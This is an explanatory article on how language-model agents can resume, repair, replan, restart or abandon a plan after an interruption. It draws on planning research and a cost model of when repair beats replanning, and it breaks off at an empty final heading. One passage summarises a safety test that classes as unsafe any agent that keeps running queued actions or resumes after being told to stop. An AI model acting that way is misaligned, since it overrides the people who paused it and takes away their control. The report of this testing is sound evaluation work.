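# Replanning versus resuming after interruption in language-model agents

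## What can interrupt an agent, and what can it do next?

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop in which it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until the task ends. The actions may be web searches, file edits, bookings or payments, and one task can take hundreds of them. Before the task ends, the user may change their mind, a website may stop responding, the program may crash, or somebody may press the stop button. The interruption leaves the agent partway through a plan, which includes the steps it intends to take and how later steps depend on earlier ones. The agent must then continue the plan, patch it, make a new one or give up. Software that runs agents mostly makes this choice by convention, regardless of how the interruption affected the plan. Tewari (2026) observes in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* that some systems replan after every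 disturbance and others retry a fixed number of times.

### The loop, the plan and the world

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the agent loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model writes to the user without requesting another tool. If the user replies, the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model with the reply added.

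Each request Codex sends is self-contained, so the prompt must include anything the agent needs to know about its earlier work. The prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step known as compaction. The model also chooses its next action anew on each pass through the loop, so it can drift from its plan at any step without being told to replan and without any log recording the change.

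Suppose an agent has to arrange a trip to a conference, and works to a plan of six steps:

1. Choose a flight.
2. Pay for it.
3. Choose a hotel.
4. Book the hotel.
5. Enter the trip in the traveller's calendar.
6. Fill in the expense form.

It has finished the first three. The traveller has a ticket, and the agent has chosen a hotel but not booked the room.

Those six lines could be in several places. Codex has a built-in tool for writing and updating a task plan. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar one. Anthropic's *Todo tracking* describes how each item moves from pending to in progress to completed, unless the agent deletes it as no longer necessary. But Claude Code now supplies that list by default only to Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models. Newer models keep track of multi-step work without one. Their plan may exist only in the conversation, perhaps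 as a remark many pages back, so a reader has to infer from the agent's actions whether it has changed the plan.

For longer jobs, an agent can keep its plan in a separate file. OpenAI's *Modernizing your Codebase with Codex* (2025) recommends a file with sections for progress, surprises and decisions, which the agent updates as it works and which a newcomer should be able to read. OpenAI's *Best practices* suggests a template for such files or, for most users, a plan mode in which Codex gathers information and asks questions before it starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent writes a plan that the user can change in a text editor, and in most sessions the agent cannot edit the source files until the user accepts the plan. If the agent later replaces an approved plan, it is changing something the user agreed to.

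The plan covers only what the agent intends to do. The record of what it has done may be the conversation, a log or a summary. Neither can guarantee that the airline actually holds a seat in the traveller's name. Zhang and Liu (2026) allow for such mismatches in *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents*, which formally describes an agent's files, retained claims, history and saved states as separate components that can contradict one another. A memory may describe an older version of a file, and a log may contain a call to an outside service whose effect nobody has confirmed.

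Some engineers now deliberately separate these components. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service in which the log of events, the loop that calls the model and the environment where the code runs can each fail independently. If the loop crashes, a new one fetches the log and continues from the last event. If the environment dies, the model receives an error, as it would from any other failed tool. This design protects the log very well, but it cannot establish whether a payment sent just before the crash reached the airline.

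Rewinding an agent leaves a similar gap. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can return to an earlier saved state, called a checkpoint. But checkpoints do not cover databases, outside services or deployed software, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, so rewinding a conversation to before step 2 does not bring back the fare.

### What an interruption changes

Interruptions differ in which of these things they disturb. The most obvious kind comes from a user who changes the goal. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, distinguish three forms. In an addition, the user supplies a further requirement, such as an extra night. In a revision, the user corrects a mistake in the request, such as naming Lisbon as the conference city when it is Porto. In a retraction, the user drops a condition, such as that the flight be direct. The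 extra night affects the hotel booking and the steps after it, while the change of city invalidates work the agent has already finished. The retraction invalidates nothing, though it may make a better plan possible.

Users also interrupt without changing the task. *IHBench* (2026), a test for voice agents, includes cases where the listener just says "mm-hm", after which the agent should resume its sentence exactly where it stopped. If the user asks an unrelated question, the agent should answer it and then return to the original task.

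In a failure of means, the goal is unchanged and the agent's memory is intact, but some step will not work as planned. For example, a flight may no longer be available, or a booking service may start refusing requests. The agent may be unable to tell whether the fault is temporary. If the service timed out, the agent may also be unable to tell whether the step took effect.

Other interruptions cause the agent to lose information. A crash can wipe out its working memory. Compaction preserves the user's requests and the main pieces of code, but Anthropic cautions that it may lose detailed instructions from early in a conversation. *ContinuityBench*, a framework for testing recovery, lists such memory limits alongside user interventions and tool failures as things that break a run. Information can also be lost in a handoff, when a new session or a different model takes over an unfinished task.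 *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. Its successor must not pay again, switch to an invoice other than the one the user confirmed, or report that the job is finished. Neither the original request nor the state of the account necessarily shows what remains to be done.

An urgent task can also take priority over the current one, changing only the order of work. How much this disrupts the first task depends on whether its surroundings change in the meantime. In *Switch-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, the agent alternates between one main task and four other unfinished ones, and each task has its own copy of the code, which stays as the agent left it. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that navigate through a physical space. The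 agent finishes the small task in hand, carries out the inserted instruction and then returns to the old sequence. By then it has moved, so it has to resume the old plan from a position the plan was not made for, with a different view and different places it can move to.

Finally, someone may withdraw the agent's permission to continue, even if the plan is sound and every tool works. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agent safety, covers orders to stop, pause, cancel or hold, and requests for manual review. It classifies an agent as unsafe if the agent runs queued actions after such a signal, resumes without clearance, or acknowledges the signal and continues anyway. Acceptable responses include holding the queue, saving a checkpoint and asking for confirmation before resuming. The agent should check whether it has permission to continue before deciding which plan is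 best.

One event can belong to more than one of these kinds. Pressing Escape in Claude Code cancels the running tool call, and the agent waits for instructions. If those instructions contain a new request, the goal changes too. If the user types a correction without pressing Escape, the agent keeps working and reads the message when its current tool calls finish.

### Six possible responses

| Response | What the agent does with the plan | What becomes of the work already done |
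|---|---|---|
| Resume | Continues it from the state the task has reached | Kept |
| Retry | Leaves it unchanged and repeats the step that failed | Kept |
| Repair | Changes the damaged part and keeps the rest | Kept |
| Replan | Makes a new plan from the current state of the world, without trying to keep the old one | Kept |
| Restart | Discards it and begins the task again | Discarded |
| Abandon | Stops pursuing the goal and reports back or hands the matter to a person | Left as it stands |

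Not all writers on the subject use this vocabulary. Tewari analyses only repair, replanning and abandonment. Zhang and Liu count rollback, a return to an earlier saved state, as a way of continuing, and treat both halting and escalation to a person as ways of withholding continuation.

Replanning and restarting are the two options people most often confuse, and the usual phrase "replanning from scratch" adds to the confusion, because only the plan starts from scratch. In Tewari's model, for example, replanning is a full reset, but the new plan is the best one available from the state after the disruption, including whatever the agent has already achieved. An agent that restarts behaves as though it had achieved nothing. Restarting a task that consists only of thinking wastes some computation, but restarting after the agent has spent money or sent messages can do real damage, because those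 actions stay done whether or not the agent takes them into account.

### The airline cancels the flight

If the airline then cancels the flight, the agent's list still has step 2 ticked off and its log still contains a receipt, so the plan and the record both look correct. All three remaining steps depend on the flight: the hotel dates depend on the day of arrival, the calendar entry on the times, and the expense form on the fare. Tewari would have the agent revisit every step downstream of a broken one. Those are the most steps the failure could affect, since later steps can remain valid if a substitute does the same job.

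An agent that resumes continues by booking the hotel. This is the right choice if the cancellation notice was for someone else's booking. Otherwise, the agent reserves a room for a guest who may not arrive, adds a cancelled flight to the calendar, and claims the fare as an expense even though the airline may soon refund it. Each of these steps can complete without an error message.

Retrying means paying for the same flight again. That might have been reasonable if the payment page had only timed out and the first payment had not gone through unnoticed. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) argues against retrying automatically after every timeout because the rule hides what is still owed and what is known to have happened. Here the flight has been cancelled, so the agent's retries fail until it runs out of attempts, or, if the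 booking site is slow to remove the flight, the agent buys a second useless ticket.

The agent can instead repair the plan by finding another flight on the same day. It keeps the hotel and changes the times in the calendar and the amount on the form. But the new flight may land after midnight, when the hotel no longer holds rooms for late arrivals, or the agent may change the flight but not the calendar entry that depends on it. A subtler risk is that the agent treats the rest of the plan as fixed and accepts two connections and a much higher fare to save a hotel it has not booked.

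Replanning would reopen all of that. The agent starts from the current situation, with a void ticket, a refund or credit due and no room reserved, and works out how best to get the traveller to the conference. It may choose a train and a hotel near the station. It can still use the refund and what it learned while comparing hotels. But it may change more than it needs to. For example, the traveller may have chosen the first hotel because a colleague was staying there, a reason that appears nowhere in the plan. The agent also has to make sure that the old plan has stopped running. Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, point out that when a system aborts one request and submits another, output and unfinished work from the old one can still get through. A hotel reservation already sent could arrive after the agent has chosen a different hotel.

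If the agent restarts, it returns to step 1 and again searches for flights, pays for one and compares hotels. The refund on the first ticket may go unclaimed because nothing in the new run refers to it. If the agent had already booked the hotel, the traveller might end up with two rooms. Restarting makes more sense when the earlier work may be wrong, since continuing from unverified progress can carry old errors forward. Even then, the agent may not have to go back to the beginning. Zhang and Liu describe a document with an approved version and a later draft that failed a check. The agent can return to the approved version and lose only the failed draft, as long as the approval still applies.

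Abandoning the trip is sensible if the next available flight lands after the conference closes, or if every alternative costs more than the agent may spend. The agent should then tell the traveller that the flight is no longer available, what the airline owes and that nobody has booked a room. An agent can also give up too soon, or stop everything when only part of the task has failed. For example, it can still pursue the refund claim if it can't find another flight.

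### How to compare the responses

Researchers can judge the outcome by whether the task succeeded, what resources it took and how much of the old plan survived. When the goal has changed, Zou and colleagues measure success against what the user wants after the final change. They measure resources by counting the agent's actions and the tokens (short pieces of text) it produces. In the trip example, the traveller's money and time would also count. To measure how much of the plan survived, researchers can use plan distance, a formal measure from older planning research that counts the actions that differ between the old plan and its replacement.

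These measures can conflict. A same-day flight at twice the price preserves nearly the whole plan, while a cheap train may preserve very little of it. A restart can produce the same six steps as before, apart from the flight number, and so appear to preserve the old plan even though the agent repeats half the work. A successful result also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In Zhang and Liu's example, an agent that went back to the rejected draft could still correct it later and deliver a good document.

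## What did planning research find before language models?

STRIPS, a planning system that controlled a robot in the early 1970s, came with a monitoring program called PLANEX, which detected failures and tried to get the robot back onto its original plan. Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, observe that most later work treated replanning as a way to save computing time and paid little attention to the quality of the new plan. Some researchers then began to ask what an agent gains by keeping an old plan.

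### A plan with three actions

A classical plan is a sequence of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can carry it out, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan solves a problem if the agent can carry out every action in order from the starting state and the goal holds at the end.

Suppose a forklift in a warehouse has to take a package from a shelf to a packing table:

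| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift the package | The forklift is at the shelf and empty; the package is on the shelf | The forklift holds the package | The forklift is empty; the package is on the shelf |
| Drive to the table | The forklift is at the shelf | The forklift is at the table | The forklift is at the shelf |
| Hand over the package | The forklift is at the table and holds the package | The package is delivered; the forklift is empty | The forklift holds the package |

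Suppose a plan has a forklift lift a package from a shelf, drive to a table and hand the package over. After the lift, the package slips off and lands on the floor. The forklift can still drive to the table, because driving doesn't require a package, but the plan fails at the next action because there is no package to hand over. A planner can detect this before the forklift moves by working out the state after each remaining action and checking whether it meets the next action's preconditions. It can then insert an action that picks the package up from the floor.

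A change of goal can also make the plan fail. If the package now has to go to another table, the agent can still carry out every action, but the package ends up on the wrong table.

This kind of checking requires written preconditions. The six-line trip plan had no table of preconditions, so an agent following it would have to work out that the hotel dates depend on the flight.

### Is changing a plan cheaper than making one?

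In *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, Nebel and Koehler (1995) proved that adding one action to an old plan is not guaranteed to take less work than planning the whole job again. They used the formal language of the forklift example, in which even deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

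They define plan modification as finding a plan for the new situation that keeps at least *k* steps of the old one. Ordinary planning is the special case where the old plan is empty and *k* is zero, so a fast method for every modification problem would also be a fast method for every planning problem.

Nebel and Koehler also considered goals that differ by a single condition, which addresses the objection that nobody wants to modify an empty plan and that a real agent's old and new problems are usually similar. Suppose a fast method could adapt any plan when its goal gains one condition. A planner could start with an empty plan and an empty goal, then add the real goal's conditions one at a time, adapting the plan after each. Ten conditions would take ten fast adaptations and would produce a complete plan from scratch. So if planning is hard, some of those adaptations must be hard too. The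 argument holds whether or not the planner tries to preserve the old plan.

Preserving as much of an old plan as possible can be harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler constructed a family of problems in which a planner can quickly find some plan, but finding one that keeps a required number of old steps is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm is fast in every case. This holds even if the starting state is unchanged and the goals differ by one condition. The added difficulty comes from choosing which steps to drop. In their construction, each choice corresponds to setting a variable in a logical formula to true or false, and the new plan works only if the whole combination satisfies the formula.

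Worst-case results show that hard cases exist, but not how often an agent will meet them. Nebel and Koehler themselves expected reuse to save time in some situations. They tested a system called SPA on problems about stacking blocks into a tower. When the old and new problems differed only in the number of blocks, adapting the old plan never took longer than making a new one. When the starting arrangements also differed, adapting the plan sometimes took more than five times as long as planning from scratch.

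With another system, MRL, reusing plans saved time on tasks such as reading and filing email but always took longer on the block problems. The difference came from matching objects in the old problem to objects in the new one. Blocks are interchangeable, so many matches are possible, whereas a message cannot be matched to a mailbox. An interrupted agent avoids most of this work because its old plan already refers to the right traveller, flight and hotel.

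De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, looked for conditions under which reusing a plan is provably manageable. In the version they studied most closely, the planner keeps the old plan intact and adds steps before and after it. Limiting the number of added steps does not make this problem manageable, under the usual assumptions of complexity theory, because each added step could be any of a great many actions.

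Limiting the choice of actions does help. If the added steps must come from a set of *k* actions, the planner can solve the problem in time *f(k)* × *n*<sup>c</sup>, where *n* is the size of the problem, *c* is a constant and *f* depends only on *k*. The time may grow steeply with *k* but only polynomially with *n*, so a long patch made from a few permitted actions can be easier to find than a short one that could use any action.

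Preserving a plan can still be worthwhile despite these results. Nebel and Koehler conclude that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense if there is a penalty for dropping steps already planned. The agent may then reasonably spend more time planning to change less of the plan.

### Measuring how much a plan has changed

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, made this disturbance something researchers could measure. They defined plan distance as a sum:

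distance = (old actions missing from the new plan) + (new actions missing from the old plan)

When the package falls, the forklift has two actions left, driving and handing over. A repair that adds "pick up the package from the floor" keeps both, so its distance from the remaining plan is 1. If the planner instead sends a second forklift to pick up the package, drive to the same table and hand it over, the new plan drops two actions and adds three, for a distance of 5.

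The count is crude because it treats the plans as sets, so reordering the same actions gives a distance of zero. It also gives every action equal weight. In the trip example, switching taxis would count as much as switching flights.

Fox and colleagues compared planning from scratch with a repair method, built on the existing planner LPG, that adapts the old plan to the new situation. Repair preserved more of the old plan and could also produce the new one more efficiently. Tewari reports that in one set of delivery problems, DriverLog-Time, repair changed 8.9% of the original plan's first-step actions, compared with 66.0% for replanning, and that repair's advantage grew with problem size. The percentages come from a single domain and cover only the start of the plan, where other people have the least time to adjust.

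The finding about speed is consistent with Nebel and Koehler's result, because a method can be fast on the problems researchers try without being guaranteed to be fast on others. Later researchers extended repair to hierarchical plans, which break large tasks into smaller ones, and *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) starts from the result of Fox and colleagues.

### Staying similar or keeping promises

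Fox and colleagues argued that the number of changed actions matters because observers and cooperating agents rely on a predictable plan. Talamadupula and colleagues examine this more closely by considering an agent that has planned for one starting state and goal. When the world changes, the agent must solve a new problem while respecting a set of constraints from the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues distinguish three versions of this problem, according to what the set contains.

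In "replanning as restart", the set of constraints is empty, so the agent may choose any plan that works. Despite the name, the agent keeps the work it has already done.

In similarity-based replanning, the agent tries to keep the new plan close to the old one, which reduces the work of checking it. Talamadupula and colleagues call this work reverification complexity. Other agents may have planned around actions that the new plan drops, and someone has to tell them. A human supervisor may want an explanation of every addition and deletion. If the planner worked from an incomplete description of the world, the changed parts may need fresh simulation before anyone can trust them. Notifying other agents involves only the dropped actions, while explaining the changes to a supervisor involves the new ones as well, so these two tasks call for slightly different measures of distance between plans.

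In commitment-based replanning, the agent tries to preserve what others are counting on, even if it uses different actions to do so. Talamadupula and colleagues take this idea from 2005 work by William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati. A commitment is a condition, such as a package being on a particular transport vehicle, and breaking it incurs a penalty. The planner can break a commitment if it has to, but prefers plans with a lower total penalty.

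These aims can conflict. Suppose the conference traveller has promised to meet a colleague for dinner at seven. After the cancellation, the agent could book the same airline's flight the next morning and keep the same hotel, which would change very little of the plan but make the traveller miss the dinner. A train that afternoon would replace most of the travel arrangements but get the traveller there by six. The flight has the smaller plan distance, but the colleague would much prefer the train.

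Talamadupula and colleagues tested the three versions on 48 simulated warehouse problems with between one and twelve packages. Packages fell off vehicles at random, and forklifts and transport vehicles broke down and needed towing to a garage. The same planner handled every case, with 90 minutes per problem, and only the constraints changed.

The planner was orders of magnitude faster when the old plan placed no constraints on it. Its plans were closest to the old ones when it was required to preserve similarity, but those plans generally broke the most commitments, even more than plans made from scratch. Talamadupula and colleagues offer two explanations. The few actions that a similar plan drops may be the ones that created a commitment, and an action that it keeps may no longer fulfil its commitment because the world has changed.

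The two experiments tested different things, which may explain why this result on speed and that of Fox and colleagues look opposite. Fox and colleagues adapted the old plan, while the warehouse planner searched from scratch every time, with similarity as an extra requirement on the result. Talamadupula and colleagues defend this design by citing Nebel and Koehler, but a worst-case theorem cannot rule out that reusing earlier work would have saved time on these 48 problems. The experiment shows that requiring a similar plan can add a lot of planning time, and that similarity is a poor substitute for finding out what other people need.

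Cushing and Kambhampati went further, arguing, in Tewari's summary, that the usual reasons for preserving a plan's structure come down to the presence of other agents. A non-refundable hotel deposit is a reason to keep the hotel even if nobody else is involved, but it doesn't require a separate preference for the old plan. A planner whose current state includes the payment will count the room as free when it compares new plans. A dinner promise is different because a planner can't infer it from the state of flights, rooms and money unless somebody has recorded it. Tewari's threshold model builds on this idea by adding a penalty for each action that a revision changes.

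### How often should an agent reconsider?

An agent also has to decide when to reconsider its plan. Constant checking wastes time, but an agent that never checks may keep pursuing a goal that no longer exists.

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that intentions serve partly to settle questions. Somebody who has decided to take the morning train can plan the rest of the day around it, and would gain little by repeatedly reconsidering the bus. In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack applied this idea to artificial agents with limited time to think. In their design, the agent rules out options that conflict with its existing plans before considering them in detail, unless an option seems important enough to override this filter.

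Their work led to a family of designs called belief-desire-intention agents. *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) describes the basic loop. The agent observes the world, updates its beliefs, and decides whether to reconsider its intentions. If it does, it generates options, chooses among them, and makes a new plan if the old one no longer fits. Otherwise it carries out the next action. Ideally, the agent would reconsider only when that would change its intentions, but it usually cannot know this without reconsidering.

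Early designers decided in advance how committed an agent would be to its plan. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff compared two extremes: bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, and cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They tested both in a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated world that changes while the agent is thinking and acting. Pollack and Ringuette had built Tileworld, which they describe in *Introducing the Tileworld*, to test how different ways of managing an agent's reasoning suit different environments.

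Schut and Wooldridge later made a similar comparison, adding a third agent that chose its own level of commitment. Their world was a grid 20 squares across, on which holes appeared and disappeared. An agent scored by reaching a hole before it vanished. The researchers varied how fast the world changed, on a scale from 1 to 80, and how long planning took, from zero to four time steps.

When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slowly changing worlds and the cautious agent did better once the rate of change passed about 28. The bold agent's advantage may seem surprising, since the cautious agent could respond to every change without losing time. Schut and Wooldridge explain it only by the intuition that an agent should stick with its plan in a stable world. When planning took four steps, the delay hurt the cautious agent most, because it planned before every move.

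The third, adaptive agent used a method that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had developed for deciding whether to think or act. Schut and Wooldridge, in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, explain the distinction with chess: choosing an opening move is one problem, and deciding whether the choice deserves any thought is another. Russell and Wefald treat thinking as an action with its own value:

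value of thinking = expected improvement in the next action − cost of the time spent

The agent's default action is the next step of its current plan. It takes that step unless the value of thinking further is positive.

Calculating that value exactly would take too long, so Schut and Wooldridge used an estimate. Their agent divides the average distance to a square on the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last reconsidered. It keeps going if its current target is nearer than the result. For example, if the average distance is 10 squares and the agent expects two new holes, the result is 5, so an agent 4 squares from its target would keep going. If it expects three new holes, the result falls to about 3.3, and the same agent would stop to reconsider.

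This agent beat the other two at every rate of change when planning took no time. When planning took four steps, it scored about the same as the bold agent with far fewer moves. As expected, it became less committed to its plans as the world changed faster. It also became less committed as planning took longer, which is more surprising because slower planning seems like a reason to plan less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more holes come and go while a slow planner is working, so its plans go out of date sooner. Their estimate also leaves out the penalty for planning time, although the general formula includes it, so the agent had no direct reason to plan less often when planning was slow.

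The adaptive agent had advantages that a travel-booking agent would lack. It could see the whole grid, its moves always worked, and the researchers told it how often holes appeared. A travel-booking agent would not be told how often flights are cancelled or people change their minds. The Tileworld agents could revise a plan only by picking a hole and working out a new route. Tewari points out that research on reconsideration covers whether an agent should think again, but does not compare repairing the old plan with replacing it.

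## When is keeping the old plan the better choice?

In November 2026, Tewari proposed a mathematical model of when an agent should repair a plan, replace it or give up, a choice that research on reconsideration had left out. In the model, the agent should repair the plan if a disruption affects no more than a certain share of it. Beyond that share, the agent should replan, unless even a fresh plan would be worth less than stopping. The threshold depends on the resources planning takes, how good patched plans are, and how far other people have relied on the old plan.

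### How much of the plan needs rechecking?

Tewari represents the remaining plan as a dependency graph. Each action is a point, and an arrow runs from one action to another if the second needs something the first produces. In the forklift plan, an arrow runs from lifting the package to handing it over. The arrows never form a loop, because no action can depend on its own result.

When a disruption breaks an action, the agent has to recheck that action and every other action it can reach by following the arrows. This set is the validation footprint. The effective depth, *d*, is the footprint's share of the remaining plan:

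*d* = actions in the footprint ÷ actions remaining

If a plan has 30 actions left and the broken one supports five others, directly or indirectly, the footprint is six actions and the depth is 6/30, or 0.2. When the airline cancelled the conference traveller's flight, all three remaining steps depended on it, so the depth was 1. If the calendar service had failed instead, and nothing else depended on the calendar entry, the depth would have been 1/3.

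The footprint overstates the damage when another action can replace the broken one. An agent that relied on the footprint alone would sometimes replan a whole trip when it only needed to swap one flight for another. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recovered best on average when a failed tool had an equivalent replacement.

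The footprint can also be too small if the agent starts counting from the wrong action. Song and Cai (2026), in *Repair the Core, Not the Symptom*, point out that a failure may be most visible at a step that only carries forward an earlier mistake. For example, if the total on an expense form is wrong because the agent misread the fare when it chose the flight, the choice of flight may be wrong too.

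### Three payoffs and one threshold

Suppose that reaching the goal with a fresh plan is worth *V* before costs, and that abandoning it is worth *W*. The three payoffs are:

- repair = *V* − *Δ(d)* − *c*<sub>R</sub>*(d)* − *σnδ*<sub>R</sub>*(d)*
- replan = *V* − *c*<sub>P</sub> − *σnδ*<sub>P</sub>
- abandon = *W*

The stability price, *σ*, is a penalty for each action that a revision changes. It represents the trouble that the change causes for people and systems relying on the old plan. The table explains the other symbols and gives Tewari's baseline values.

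| Quantity | Symbol | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Actions remaining | *n* | 30 |
| Value of reaching the goal | *V* | 40 |
| Cost of replanning | *c*<sub>P</sub> | 3 |
| Cost of repair | *c*<sub>R</sub>*(d)* | 6*d*<sup>1.2</sup> |
| Quality lost by repairing instead of replanning | *Δ(d)* | 8*d*<sup>1.5</sup> |
| Plan distance per action, replanning | *δ*<sub>P</sub> | 0.8 |
| Plan distance per action, repair | *δ*<sub>R</sub>*(d)* | 0.25*d* |

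The basic version assumes that the agent knows the depth of the damage and that both repair and replanning always succeed. Repair has zero cost at a depth of zero, and its cost, its loss of quality and the number of actions it changes rise continuously with depth. Replanning has a positive cost that doesn't depend on the damage, because the agent plans afresh from wherever it is. When the whole plan is damaged, repair still changes no more of it than replanning would, but the cost of repair and the loss of quality must together be at least as large as the cost of replanning. The penalty for disturbing others is proportional to the number of changed actions.

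Subtracting the payoff of replanning from that of repair gives repair's advantage:

*c*<sub>P</sub> − *c*<sub>R</sub>*(d)* − *Δ(d)* + *σn*[*δ*<sub>P</sub> − *δ*<sub>R</sub>*(d)*]

At a depth of zero, the total is positive because the agent would do the work of replanning and gain nothing. As the depth *d* grows, every term that depends on it lowers the total, so the total can cross zero only once. The depth at which it crosses is the threshold. If the total is still positive at a depth of 1, repair is better than replanning however bad the damage.

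With a stability penalty of zero, the baseline threshold is the depth *d* at which 6*d*<sup>1.2</sup> + 8*d*<sup>1.5</sup> equals 3, or about 0.32. The agent therefore repairs the plan if it has to recheck nine or fewer of the 30 actions.

Now suppose the price is 0.25 per changed action. Replanning changes 0.8 × 30 = 24 actions and incurs a charge of 6, twice the cost of the planning itself. Repair changes at most 7.5 actions, for a charge of less than 2. The threshold rises to about 0.65, or 19 actions. The payoffs at three depths show the effect:

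| Depth | Repair, price 0 | Replan, price 0 | Repair, price 0.25 | Replan, price 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 38.4 | 37.0 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 0.5 | 34.6 | 37.0 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| 0.8 | 29.7 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 31.0 |

At a depth of 0.5, the repaired plan is worse than a fresh one by 2.4 when planning effort is included, but replanning changes about 20 more actions. The agent should therefore keep the repaired plan if the penalty for each changed action is at least 0.12 (2.4 divided by 20). For a completely damaged plan, the threshold is about 0.67. Above that penalty, repair always beats replanning, which Tewari calls stability lock-in.

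A high stability penalty can also make the agent abandon its goal. Suppose abandoning the goal is worth 30, because the agent could do something else useful, and the stability penalty is 0.4. A new plan is then worth 40 − 3 − 9.6 = 27.4, so the agent never replans. It repairs the old plan up to a depth of about 0.66 and abandons the goal beyond that, even though a new plan would have reached the goal.

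The overhead of changing a plan favours repair over replanning only if it grows with the number of changes, as it would if a manager reviewed them one by one. If the manager instead gives a single approval for any revision, however small, the overhead is the same whether the agent repairs or replans, so it doesn't affect the choice between them, though it does make abandoning the goal more attractive.

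### Is a small repair really cheap?

Repairing slight damage takes almost no computation when a planner can edit a few actions and leave the rest alone, but a language model may have to reread the whole plan to change one line. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, measured token use on travel itineraries with Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Flash. When one booking became unavailable, local editing used an average of about 19,500 to 24,200 tokens, depending on the model, although a successful edit changed only about one item. Full replanning used 938 to 1,369 tokens.

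That gap is due to the particular systems as well as the two approaches. In the replanning system, the language model was called only once, to extract the traveller's requirements, and a conventional solver built the itinerary. Still, the gap shows that repairing one item can take far more work than making a whole new plan.

Tewari allows for a nearly flat repair cost and finds that the broad pattern holds, although the agent may be indifferent over a range of depths instead of having a single threshold. The level of the flat cost matters more. If repair in the baseline always cost 2, the threshold at a stability price of zero would fall from 0.32 to 0.25. If it always cost more than 3, the agent would never repair, since a new plan would be better and cost less. But with a stability price of 0.25, the agent would repair up to a depth of about 0.52 even at a flat cost of 5.

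Designers can reduce the number of tokens needed to repair a plan by showing the language model less of it. Song and Cai built a method that picks out a small connected group of steps likely to be spreading an error and has the model repair only those. On artificial planning graphs, with GPT-4o-mini, it recovered as well as a method that gave the model the whole graph, using up to 7.4 times fewer tokens per successful repair. Both methods repair the existing plan, so the result doesn't show that either uses fewer tokens than replanning. It does suggest that the number of tokens a repair takes depends partly on how well the agent can locate the fault.

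### Why one broken step can do so much damage

The average footprint depends on how tightly the plan's actions are linked. If exactly one action breaks, and each is equally likely to be the one, the average number of actions to recheck is:

1 + *R(G)* ÷ *n*

Here *G* is the dependency graph and *R(G)* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other actions. The 1 is the broken action itself. Adding up each action's dependants gives *R(G)*, because each pair is counted once, under the earlier action. Dividing by *n* gives the average number of dependants per action.

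In a serial plan of 30 actions, each action depends on all the ones before it. The first has 29 dependants, the second has 28, and so on, for a total of 435. An action's footprint, which includes the action itself and its dependants, averages 15.5 actions. No plan of the same length can have a larger average, because every pair of actions is already linked.

Three separate chains of ten contain 45 linked pairs each, 135 in total, and the average footprint falls to 5.5. Splitting a long serial plan into equal parallel chains divides the average footprint by nearly the number of chains. In this shorter example, splitting the plan into three chains divides it by 2.8.

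With the baseline figures, the shape of the plan makes a large difference to how often the agent should repair it:

| Shape of the plan | Average footprint | Breaks repaired, price 0 | Breaks repaired, price 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain of 30 | 15.5 | 30% | 63% |
| Three chains of ten | 5.5 | 90% | 100% |
| 30 independent actions | 1 | 100% | 100% |

When the penalty is zero, the agent repairs the plan if the footprint is nine actions or fewer. In the single chain, only the last nine of the 30 actions (30%) have a footprint that small. In the three chains, 27 of the 30 actions (90%) do, because only the first action in each chain has a footprint of ten.

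The 90% figure is sensitive to the cost of a new plan. Replanning beats repair by only 0.15 at a footprint of ten, so if a new plan cost 3.2 instead of 3, the agent would repair every break in the three chains. The contrast with the single chain is much more robust, because most breaks there are far beyond the threshold.

The 30% depends on the agent learning of breaks in advance. An agent that discovers a break only when it tries the next step of a serial plan always finds a depth of 1, because everything left to do depends on that step. It would replan every time unless the stability price were above 0.67. It could repair more of its plans by checking later steps before reaching them, for example by confirming that the hotel still has rooms while choosing a flight.

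The formula gives only an upper limit when several actions break at once, because their footprints may overlap. Tewari suggests rewarding planners for plans with fewer dependencies where the task allows. The trip plan can't be simplified much this way, since the hotel dates depend on the flight in any ordering. A research task that collects figures from ten unrelated websites could easily be planned as ten short chains.

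### What if new plans cost nothing?

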